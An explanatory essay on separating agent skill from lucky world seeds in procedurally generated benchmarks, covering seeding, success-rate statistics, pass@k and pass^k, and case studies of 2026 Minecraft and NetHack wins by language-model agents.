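# Separating Capability from Lucky World Seeds in Procedurally Generated Agent Benchmarks

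## How generated worlds bring luck into an agent's score

An agent benchmark is a standard test for a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. This program, the agent, is now often a language model connected to a game or a computer. Many of these benchmarks build a new world for every run by procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes the maps, levels and hidden objects that a designer would otherwise make by hand. The technique comes from video games, and several of the best-known benchmarks are video games.

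Generated worlds differ in difficulty. An agent that finds a diamond may have searched well, or it may have started a few steps from the ore, and its score is the same either way. Measuring the agent's ability requires separating skill from luck, which starts with understanding how worlds are generated.

### From a seed to a world

A world generator makes a long series of choices, such as whether to place a hill or a plain, a wall or a door, iron or ordinary stone. It bases these choices on a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the world seed, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The world generator computes a map, a starting point and contents that the player cannot see yet from this seed.

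Take Minecraft, in which the player digs, gathers and builds in a landscape of cubes. The seed is a number or a short piece of text, and the world it yields is practically unlimited, because the game computes new terrain only as the player approaches. One seed may start the player in a forest beside an open cave, another on an island with hardly a tree. Players trade seeds for attractive worlds on dedicated websites, and speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible, sometimes pick a favourable one on purpose. (A seed means nothing without its generator. After an update that changes how Minecraft builds terrain, the old number gives a different world, so an evaluator has to write down the game version too.)

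NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, mixes fixed and random structure. The hero descends through more than 50 generated levels to fetch an amulet and then has to get out again. According to NetHackWiki's *Dungeons of Doom*, the entrance to a side branch, the Gnomish Mines, is always on one of levels 2 to 4, and a landmark, the Oracle, is on one of levels 5 to 9. A hero who starts on level 1 therefore has to go down between four and eight levels to reach the Oracle, depending on the dungeon. Luck also matters within a level. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), which turned the game into a research test bed, notes that the stairs down occasionally appear close to where the hero starts.

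### Why not use one fixed map?

An agent can memorise a world that is the same in every episode. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Go-Explore, then the best method for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game responds to the same actions in the same way every time, so Go-Explore could store action sequences that led back to places it had reached, then explore from there. This is an impressive solution to that one game, but it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in a world it had never seen.

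Küttler and colleagues measured the effect in NetHack. They trained agents on restricted sets of world seeds and tested them on 100 held-out seeds. Agents trained on only a few seeds scored high on those and poorly on the new ones. Test performance rose steadily with the number of training seeds, but the gap between training and test scores became narrow only from about 1,000 training seeds upwards. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *BALROG*, their collection of six games for language models, that an agent is unlikely to meet the same instance twice because every environment is procedurally generated. A model may still know the game from NetHack guides, which explain monsters and items but can't give the route through a dungeon that has not been generated yet.

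A drawback of generated worlds is that their difficulty varies. When Küttler and colleagues tested their agents on finding the Oracle, all of them failed, "except for one lucky valkyrie episode" (a valkyrie is one of the game's character types). On a fixed map, success would depend on whether the agent knew the way, rather than on luck.

### Four test beds

The classic Minecraft task is to obtain a diamond. Its steps have a strict order because each pickaxe lets the player mine the material needed for the next. The player cuts a log, turns it into planks, and uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table. With these, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. The stone is used to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots, which are combined with more sticks to make an iron pickaxe, the only one of the three that can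 mine a diamond. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which agents started at a random place in a random world and had 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of game time. They earned points for each item on the way, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond.

Luck affects some steps in this chain more than others. Trees are common in most places, whereas diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020, *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*). One team's agent in the 2021 contest made the iron pickaxe in 70% of its runs and found a diamond in 10%. Part of that drop must come from poor searching and part from worlds with no diamond within reach in the time left, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how large each part is. Agents have since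 gone much further. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports a run in which four agents finished the whole game from a newly generated world.

NetHack also varies the hero. A player can be a wizard, a tourist, a valkyrie or one of several other roles, each with its own starting equipment. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts) describes the difficulty as varying immensely between roles. Küttler and colleagues' agents reached the stairs down, a simple task, in about 50% of episodes as a tourist and 80% as a wizard. They trained a separate agent for each role, so the difference isn't purely due to starting equipment. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) documents the first recorded win by a language model, which played as a dwarven valkyrie.

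Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower along a branching map, fights monsters and builds a deck from cards offered along the way. The seed determines the map and much of what the game offers. Raising a separate difficulty setting makes every run harder. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, on which the leading models win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

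*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) introduced the research tool that produces the smallest worlds, which are grids of coloured tiles and objects with rules and goals that the agent cannot see. They run fast enough for a laptop to complete a full experiment. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used a 7 by 7 grid in which the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball, with a green key as a distraction.

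### Where the randomness in a run comes from

The world seed is only one of several places where chance gets in.

| Source | What it affects | Can a benchmark fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| World seed | Map, starting point, placement of objects | Usually, if the game accepts a chosen seed |
| Random events during play | Combat rolls, what a dead monster drops | Sometimes, if the game exposes its random numbers |
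| Agent randomness | Which action or sentence the model samples | Yes with saved weights and a seeded sampler; usually not for a model behind an online service |
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the training worlds | Yes for whoever trains the agent; a finished model comes from a single training run |
| Machine and time limit | How far a run gets; sometimes the world itself | The limit, yes; the machine, mostly |

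The first two rows are harder to separate than they look. *What is seeding?*, an essay by a developer of the dungeon game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup (DCSS), explains why. Older versions of the game used a single stream of random numbers for both fights and level building, and they built each level only when the player entered it. An extra sword swing used up a number, which could change every level built afterward. Two agents with the same seed would start in the same place but soon be in different dungeons.

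The NetHack environment had a similar problem until StephenOman (2025), one of its developers, added a second seed for the layout. The program now uses one stream of random numbers to build levels and another for play, so a benchmark can keep the dungeon layout fixed and leave combat random. The separation is probably not complete. The layout stream seems to continue from one level to the next. If so, an agent that visits the Gnomish Mines first would get different levels from one that goes straight down. Which monsters appear also depends on the hero's experience level, which depends on how the agent has played.

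A seed can also fix different things in different set-ups of the same software. In the study by Reveron-Fonseca, one number fixes the walls, the agent's position and the objects. *XLand-100B* (2024), a dataset built with the same tool, describes a layout that the user selects in advance and objects that move at every reset. The same seed therefore may not produce the same world, but this is simple to check by generating the world twice and comparing the results.

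An agent's score can also depend on the computer it runs on. Dungeon Crawl's developer found that some seeds produced different dungeons on different computers, because the systems listed files in different orders or the processors rounded fractions differently. A time limit in minutes gives an agent on a slow connection fewer actions, which a limit on steps avoids.

Fixing a source of randomness makes a run repeatable, but the run may still be atypical. Reveron-Fonseca tied action sampling to the map seed, so the same weights on the same map always gave the same result. That result was still only one draw out of many, so Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the saved agents with fresh sampling seeds.

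### Luck and capability

Call a world $w$, and let $p(w)$ be the chance that a given agent succeeds in it under a given time limit. This chance already averages over combat rolls and over the agent's own sampling: it is the share of successes the agent would reach if it could play the same world again and again from the start. If the benchmark draws world $w$ with probability $\pi(w)$, the agent's true success rate is the mean

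$$\mu=\sum_w \pi(w)\,p(w).$$

Nobody can run every world. An evaluator draws $n$ of them, runs the agent once in each, writes down $y_i=1$ for a success and $y_i=0$ for a failure, and reports the average $\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_i y_i$. Luck is the gap between that result and the mean, $\hat\mu-\mu$, and it has two parts:

$$\hat\mu-\mu=\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(y_i-p(w_i)\bigr)+\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i p(w_i)-\mu\Bigr).$$

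Luck in an agent's score has two parts. The first comes from how the runs happened to go in the worlds the evaluator drew, and it shrinks with more runs in those worlds. The second comes from which worlds the evaluator drew, and it shrinks only with more worlds.

An invented example shows how large the second part can get. Suppose one world in five is easy, and a weak agent succeeds 90% of the time in easy worlds and 10% of the time in the others. Its mean success rate is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$. If five worlds are drawn at random, the probability that none is easy is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and the agent's expected score on those five is then 10%. The probability that two or more are easy is about 26%, and the expected score is then at least 42%. If a single run succeeds, the probability that it took place in an easy world is $0.18/0.26$, or about 69%.

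A second agent that succeeds 26% of the time in every world has the same mean score as the first. If each run uses a freshly drawn world, no number of runs can distinguish the two agents, because each has a 26% chance of success on every run. The difference appears when each agent plays the same world a hundred times: the second succeeds in about 26 runs, while the first succeeds in about 90 or about 10, depending on the world.

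Capability is therefore better understood as the whole profile $p(w)$, the agent's chance of success in each world, than as the single number $\mu$. The first agent can do little more than exploit a good start, while the second is more than twice as likely to succeed in a hard world. Each value of $p(w)$ depends on the agent as well as the world. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* notes that expert players have shown nearly every NetHack game to be winnable, so an expert may rarely die in a dungeon that kills a weak agent nine times in ten. The time limit also affects $p(w)$. If the nearest diamond is more than 18,000 steps away, $p(w)$ is zero for every agent.

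When researchers train the agents themselves, each training seed $s$ produces a different agent with its own profile, $p_s(w)$. To support a claim about the training method, they need to average over training seeds as well as worlds. If they average over worlds for a single trained model, the result applies only to that model.

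## Deciding what a success is meant to show

People will want to draw different conclusions from a game won in one world. Some want to know whether any agent can do the task at all, and others whether they can rely on a particular agent. The evaluator has to choose which claim to test before the first run, because that choice determines how many worlds to use, how many times to replay each one, and which conditions to hold fixed.

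### Four claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Meaning in terms of $p(w)$ and $\mu$ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can be done | $p(w)>0$ in at least one world | One verified success, with its conditions |
| It is usually done | $\mu$ is above a stated level, such as 50% | A success rate over many worlds |
| Agent A is better than agent B | $\mu_A>\mu_B$ | Rates for both agents under the same conditions |
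| It cannot be done | $\mu$ is below a stated, very low level | Many failures in a serious attempt, which give an upper bound |

To show that a task can be done at all, one success is enough, even a lucky one. An agent that finds a diamond three steps from its starting point has still found a diamond. The evaluator may even choose a favourable world on purpose, as long as they disclose this along with the game version, difficulty, tools, time limit and any human help. But such an existence proof is only interesting if blind chance is an unlikely explanation. An agent that presses random keys will occasionally find the stairs in NetHack, which is no evidence that it can navigate.

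A claim that an agent usually succeeds needs a success rate and a description of the worlds in which it was measured. In Chen's results for Slay the Spire, the best models usually win at the easiest setting and usually lose at the hardest, so the claim depends on the difficulty setting, which a headline may leave out. A comparison of two agents needs this information for both, since any difference in their conditions can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

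The claim that an agent can't do a task is the hardest to support. An agent that succeeds in 10% of worlds will fail in 20 fresh worlds in a row about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), so 20 straight failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do the task. More failures lower the highest success rate that still fits the results, but they never bring it to zero.

A failure is also evidence only about the agent and the tools that the evaluator tried. In January 2026 Kenny described building a NetHack harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and watching several models struggle with it. In September a newer model won, using a harness it had written itself. Although the January failures were decent evidence about those models in that harness, they were a poor guide to what language models would manage eight months later.

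One success is enough to show that a task can be done, but it may barely change the estimated success rate. In the early NetHack experiments, for example, a lone valkyrie found the Oracle, which showed that success was possible but still very rare.

### A fixed panel or every world

A rate can refer to two different sets of worlds. One is a panel, meaning a fixed list of world seeds on which the evaluator tests every agent. The other is everything the generator can make, weighted by how often it makes it. For a panel of $n$ worlds the quantity of interest is

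$$\mu_{\text{panel}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i),$$

and for the generator it is the mean $\mu$ over all worlds.

Replaying a panel can measure $\mu_{\text{panel}}$ to any precision, but it doesn't bring the estimate any closer to $\mu$. Take the weak agent from the earlier example, which succeeds 26% of the time over the whole generator but only 10% of the time outside the easy worlds. Suppose the evaluator draws five worlds, none of them easy, and runs the agent 200 times in each. The thousand runs will give a score of 10%, give or take about two percentage points, which is precise for those five worlds but far below the agent's success rate over the whole generator.

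An evaluator may only need to know how an agent performs on a fixed set of seeds. For example, a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change broke the agent can use the same 50 seeds every night. But a 60% win rate on those seeds does not by itself show that the agent wins 60% of its games. To make that broader claim, the evaluator has to draw the seeds at random and include the uncertainty from having drawn only 50.

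"Every world" also needs a definition. If a NetHack agent has played only valkyries, we know its success rate for valkyries but not for tourists. Similarly, if a Minecraft agent has played only on Easy, we don't know its success rate on other difficulties.

### The Minecraft run as an existence proof

In October 2026 Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon had defeated the Ender Dragon, the monster whose death counts as finishing Minecraft. To reach the dragon, a player has to build a portal to a second dimension, the Nether, and bring back materials for twelve objects called Eyes of Ender, which activate another portal in an underground stronghold. The agents acted by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character and gives the agents information that a human player could not see.

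The evidence that the win happened is good. The server's log records it 27 hours and 14 minutes after the agents ran their first program. The researchers kept all 2,783 programs run by then, and none contained server commands, which the agents could have used to cheat. Nobody intervened during the run.

The researchers let the game generate the world at random and used no pre-scouted seed. Nobody had picked the world for being favourable, but it could still have been easy by chance. One agent found 55 blocks of lava in a village near the start. This helped because players build the portal to the Nether from obsidian, which forms where water meets lava. The team lit its portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

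The lava probably affected the finishing time more than the outcome. The slow parts came later. Getting one of the materials back from the Nether took more than six hours, and the dragon fight took nearly fourteen. Under a limit of 15 minutes of game time, as in the 2021 diamond contest, a find like this could have decided whether the run succeeded. Other features of the world, such as the 1.3 km distance from the village to the stronghold, may have mattered more without looking like luck, but it is impossible to tell from one world.

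The players died 605 times, and the dragon caused 69 of those deaths. In Minecraft a dead player returns to life in the same world and can try again, so the run shows that the team could recover from failure and learn from it, but not that it could do any particular step safely. On this evidence, the team would have failed a version of the task that ended at the first death.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the game was set to Easy difficulty, on which monsters do less damage, and that the model had extensive knowledge of Minecraft from its training data. They report that 22% of the programs ended in an error and that the server restarted six times. They also note that this was a single run, the first they launched, "which cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds".

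An agent with a 5% success rate would succeed in a single run one time in twenty. So one success in one run is reasonable evidence against a success rate of 1% or 2%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 95%.

The claim to be first also depends on the conditions. Faldor and colleagues cite two earlier projects that reported killing the dragon. In one, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 played at Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. In the other, an agent played a fixed seed known from speedrunning at Peaceful difficulty. Since AI had reportedly already killed the dragon, the Argon run established only that general-purpose coding agents could do so in a random world on Easy, with the standard library and no game-specific tools written by people.

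### The NetHack win

Kenny's agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won a game of NetHack 3.6.7 on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns on the public server Hardfought. The server published a record of the game, so other people can check the result. Kenny did not write any of the harness or read its code.

The agent had access to the game's source code, which contains the rules, including many that players would otherwise learn by dying, but no map of the dungeon the server will generate. The win therefore shows that an agent can win with the source code available, but not whether the same model could win from what it remembers of the game or by working out the rules as it plays.

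This was the third attempt, and the first had come close. One win in three attempts is consistent with a wide range of win rates around the estimate of 33%. The chance of winning at least one of three games is 27% for an agent that wins 10% of its games and 88% for one that wins half. Both figures assume that the same agent played all three games. If it improved its harness or notes between games, the earlier attempts are evidence about weaker agents, and only the winning game counts towards the win rate of the agent that won.

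In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, however, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by bots and AI agents so far, including Astra's, as "skin-of-their-teeth affairs involving lucky seeds" and beginner-friendly roles. All three work at Antithesis, a software-testing company that has built its own system for beating NetHack, so they have a reason to play down other people's results. They are right about the role, since the valkyrie is a standard recommendation for new players. The claim about lucky seeds is harder to judge, because a smooth game can come from an easy dungeon or from good play, and the record of a win looks much the same either way. Weaker agents would have to play the same dungeon before anyone could call it easy.

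A single NetHack win is an existence proof that a language model can beat the game, however lucky the dungeon was. It doesn't show that language models can now beat NetHack reliably, as a good chess player beats a beginner. To show that, someone has to run the agent in many dungeons and count its wins.

### Why two Minecraft runs don't rank two models

According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the evaluation company Vals AI ran GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours in September 2026, and the model got further than any other system had in that test. It then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the agent's bed, which marks where a player returns after dying. Astra had lost its equipment and its return point, and it spent several hours growing potatoes.

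Gemini 4 Argon's team killed the dragon in 27 hours and Astra did not kill it in 141, but this doesn't establish that Argon is the better Minecraft player. One reason is that the difference could be due to chance. Suppose Astra is in fact better, with a 60% chance of killing the dragon against Argon's 40%. If each has one run, Argon succeeds and Astra fails with probability $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, or about one time in six. The two runs end the same way 48% of the time.

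More runs would fix that, but not the differences between the set-ups. Argon had four players in one world, so its 27 hours amount to about 109 player-hours, while Astra seems to have played alone. The worlds also differed, and the tools and difficulty may have too.

An accident in the Argon run shows how much a team can matter. One player drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two agents sent the exact location to a teammate, who picked up the items two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. Without teammates nearby, the loss could have set the run back as much as Astra's exploding chest did. If both set-ups ran a thousand times, we could reliably compare two packages, each made of a model, a harness, a team size and a set of game settings, but we still could not tell which model is better.

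Claims of a record have the same weakness. Tom's Hardware wrote on September 16 that Astra had gone further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. The Claude Opus 5 project dates its dragon kill to September 15, the day before. Claims about which system went furthest mean little unless the systems all start from the same place with the same equipment.

### Several attempts at the same world

If one run shows so little, the obvious remedy is to run the agent again. What the additional runs show depends on whether the agent gets the same world or a new one.

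Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For independent attempts in a world with success chance $p(w)$, these are $1-(1-p(w))^k$ and $p(w)^k$. The benchmark's score is the average over its worlds:

$$\text{pass@}k=\sum_w\pi(w)\bigl[1-(1-p(w))^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\sum_w\pi(w)\,p(w)^k.$$

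For $k=1$, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate $\mu$. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, and pass^k falls or stays the same. Pass@k matters when someone can recognise a success and discard the failures, while pass^k matters when each failure does damage.

Suppose two agents both succeed 20% of the time on average. The steady agent has a 20% chance of success in every world. The all-or-nothing agent always succeeds in one-fifth of the worlds and never succeeds in the rest. Over five attempts, they compare as follows.

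| Five attempts | Steady agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, at least one success | 67.2% | 20% |
| Same world, five successes | 0.03% | 20% |
| New world each time, at least one success | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| New world each time, five successes | 0.03% | 0.03% |

As before, running the two agents once in each of 20 new worlds can't tell them apart. Running them twice, rather than five times, in each of ten worlds is nearly always enough if the evaluator looks for worlds where the agent won once and lost once. The all-or-nothing agent never produces such a split, while the steady agent does so in 32% of worlds ($2\times0.2\times0.8$). The chance that the steady agent produces no split in ten worlds is therefore $0.68^{10}$, or about 2%.

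(Retries in the same world can at best match retries in new worlds, on average. They match only if the agent has the same chance everywhere. The larger the gap between the two, the more the agent's success depends on which world it gets.)

To estimate these measures from real runs, an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at each task, with $m$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the successes $c$. The estimates for that task are

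$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\quad\text{for pass@}k,\qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\quad\text{for pass\^{}}k.$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ is the fraction of possible selections of $k$ attempts, from the $m$ recorded, that contain at least one success. The estimate of pass^$k$ is the fraction that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and $k=5$, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore $1-21/252$, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because a selection of five can't contain only successes when just three attempts succeeded.

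### What 60,000 attempts showed

The largest measurement of this kind comes from programming rather than games. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

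Most published scores on such benchmarks come from a single run through the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times without changing anything. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same harness and settings. A developer who got the low score before a change and the high score after it would have reported a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

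Setting the sampling temperature to zero did not help. At that setting a model should always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so every run should be identical. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers process requests together cause small differences, which then grow. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

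Repeated attempts show how an agent's success rate varies across tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, both would have been 34.4%. Its results fall between these two cases. It solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and on many the outcome changes from run to run. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different harness, solved 63.5% on one attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

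These tasks have no world seeds. Every run used the same panel of 500 problems, so the spread between runs measures only how much an agent's score varies when it repeats them. For DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If every run had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points ($\sqrt{0.344\times0.656/500}$), because the mix of easy and hard tasks would also have changed. A benchmark that generates new worlds for every run has this extra variation, and with 50 worlds instead of 500, both standard deviations would be about three times as large.

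Small improvements therefore take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical spread, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A one-point improvement requires 36 runs, which on this benchmark means 18,000 attempts per agent. One or two runs can be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

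Some results not labeled pass@k also involve repeated attempts. Kenny's win on the third try was a success within three attempts, presumably in three different dungeons, so it can't show whether the agent would win again in the dungeon it beat. The Argon team's 69 deaths to the dragon were retries in the same world, within what counts as a single run.

Ryan and colleagues report that their system finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. This is a success rate over many dungeons, which cannot be calculated from either of the 2026 first completions. But the system searches through possible courses of a game, so the 80% is probably the share of dungeons where it found at least one winning course. That would make it a pass@k with a very large $k$. An agent that has to play each dungeon once, without going back, could win far less often in the same dungeons.

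## Measuring how easy the worlds are

A world is easy if even a weak agent succeeds in it far more often than it does on average across worlds. A strong agent's win alone, such as one of the first in NetHack, isn't enough to tell whether the world was easy.

### What makes a world easy

Sometimes an agent starts close to what it needs. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft world in which an agent has to make a bed. The quick ways are to kill a sheep for its wool or to take a finished bed from a village. The agent can reach neither a sheep nor a village within three minutes, so its best plan is to kill a spider and turn the string it drops into wool. An agent that starts beside a village can pick up a bed there. The starting point can matter as much as the seed. *MCU* (2023), a collection of Minecraft tasks, stores suitable starting coordinates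 for each seed, because a task such as reaching a village needs a start near one.

The target may also be in plain view. Iron is common and often exposed in caves, as Yi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *EviCraft* (2026), whereas diamonds are rare and lie deep underground. An agent that walks into the right cave gets iron without searching for it.

Loot can let an agent skip steps. In Minecraft, for instance, a chest of iron ingots would spare the agent both mining and smelting. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos and saw it find villages and take rare items from their chests. The game places villages at random, so only some worlds offer this help.

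A start without early enemies is harder to document, because a monster that never turns up leaves no trace in the results. Bad luck is easier to see. In one of Küttler and colleagues' NetHack tasks, the hero has to reach the stairs together with a pet. If a monster kills the pet or it falls through a trap door, the agent can't complete the task, however well it plays. Success rates were 11 to 25 percentage points lower than on the plain staircase task, depending on the hero's role. (Some of that drop must come from the extra work of keeping the animal close.)

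The hero's role can also make a game easier. In Küttler and colleagues' eating task, monks and tourists start with food in their packs, while valkyries and wizards have to hunt. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest that rotated the roles and tested each finalist over 4,096 games. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, but one in 20 of its valkyries scored more than 30,000. Because no program won the game, the organisers ranked them by median score, which a few lucky games hardly affect. The best hand-written program's median was nearly three times that of the best program using a neural network. Comparing only each side's best game would have raised the ratio to about five.

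### Why luck matters most when successes are rare

Let $e$ be the share of worlds that are easy, $p_E$ the agent's success rate in those worlds, and $p_H$ its success rate in the rest. The overall rate $\mu$ and the share $S$ of all successes that come from easy worlds are

$$\mu=e\,p_E+(1-e)\,p_H,\qquad S=\frac{e\,p_E}{e\,p_E+(1-e)\,p_H}.$$

Suppose 2% of worlds are easy, and the agent succeeds in 50% of runs in those worlds and 0.1% of runs in the others. Its overall success rate is $0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.001$, or about 1.1%. The easy worlds contribute 1 percentage point of that, which is 91% of the successes, so a recording of a successful run probably shows an easy world.

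The picture changes as the agent improves in the hard worlds, even if nothing else does:

| Success rate in hard worlds | Overall success rate | Share of successes from easy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 9% |
| 40% | 40.2% | 2% |

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an agent can succeed 500 times as often in easy worlds as in hard ones only if it almost never succeeds in the hard ones.

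A low score of this kind is also unstable. If the 1.1% agent plays 100 fresh worlds, there is a 13% chance that none of them is easy, which lowers its expected score to 0.1%, and a 14% chance that four or more are easy, which raises it to at least 2.1%. Real progress barely changes the score. Doubling the agent's success rate in the hard worlds, from 0.1% to 0.2%, raises the overall rate only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

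In practice nobody knows $e$, $p_E$ or $p_H$ beforehand, but a rough guess at $e$ is enough to put an upper limit on the share of successes that come from easy worlds. Easy worlds add at most $e$ to the agent's success rate $\mu$, even if it wins all of them, so they account for at most $e/\mu$ of its successes. If 2% of worlds are easy and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, at least nine-tenths of its successes come from other worlds.

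### The early diamond rates

Minecraft's diamond task has a history of very low success rates, which makes it a good place to apply this reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare their own agent, DEPS, in which a language model plans and a separate controller acts, with earlier ones:

| Agent | Runs with a diamond | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early reinforcement learning | About 0.1% | 15 minutes; simplified controls |
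| DEPS | 0.59% | 10 minutes; no training specifically for diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | 2% | A modified game in which blocks break more easily |
| VPT | Almost 20% | 10 minutes; mouse and keyboard; rewards for each item on the way |

(Wang and colleagues say that VPT had 20 minutes, but Baker and colleagues, who built it, used 10-minute episodes.)

The conditions differ too much to read the table as a ranking. The time limit alone can decide whether a run counts as a success. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded play, found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes. Those roughly seven successes took 20.7 minutes on average, so a limit of 10 or 15 minutes would probably have removed most of them. A fine-tuned version of VPT scored 0% in the same comparison, presumably because it lacked the reinforcement learning behind the 20% result.

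The 2021 diamond contest shows how much the rules can affect results even when the time limit stays the same. In the research track, Kanervisto and colleagues banned hand-written behaviour and limited training to eight million steps, and no agent found a diamond. In the other track, entrants could use almost any method. The winning agent, which chose from 20 hand-designed actions and trained on 2.5 billion frames, found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes.

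Terrain and controls also matter. DEPS got a diamond 50% of the time in a text version of Minecraft that keeps the crafting and mining rules but has no landscape to cross. In a different 3D set-up, with another controller and a newer version of the game, it succeeded 1.84% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the text and 3D versions mainly to the controllers, though the text version also removes the need to search for diamonds.

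The overall success rates don't show how many of the early diamonds came from easy worlds, but they do limit the possibilities. If an agent found diamonds in 5% of its runs in one of every 50 worlds and never in the others, its overall rate would be 0.1%. Luck with the world could explain that whole result. It could explain all of VPT's 20% only if at least a fifth of all worlds were easy.

A success rate as low as the 0.59% for diamonds also takes many runs to measure. Wang and colleagues say they ran every task 30 times, but one success in 30 runs would be 3.3%, so the diamond figure must come from more runs. Both one success in 170 runs and ten in 1,700 would give 0.59%, but the single success could depend on one good world.

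Agents do far better in 2026. The strongest model that Yi and colleagues tested reached a diamond in 72% of one-hour runs without being able to see through rock. At that success rate, rare easy worlds hardly affect the diamond score, but they can still affect scores on later goals that agents seldom reach.

### Running agents that ought to fail

A null baseline is the score an agent gets on the same worlds by doing nothing or acting at random. It shows how much of a score requires no skill.

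The best-known warning comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent is supposed to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scoring program counted an empty answer as a success on these tasks. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

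Zhu and colleagues then wrote the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a set of questions for people who build or use such benchmarks. One question in the version published by UIUC Kang Lab, their research group at the University of Illinois, is whether a benchmark reports the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. The checklist's code repository now has a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench.

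For generated worlds, the evaluator should first run a do-nothing agent in every test world, under the same time limit and scoring rules as the real agent. If this agent succeeds, either the world started out meeting the goal, it came to meet the goal by itself, or the scoring is wrong. The evaluator should then run a random agent, which picks among the same actions as the real one.

In a hard game, a random agent may fail in every world, so its scores can't be used to compare how easy the worlds are. Baker and colleagues point out that even an agent already facing a tree has to choose "attack" 60 times in a row to get one log. They put a random agent's chance of doing so at $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion. Such an agent would score zero even in a world with diamonds beside the starting point.

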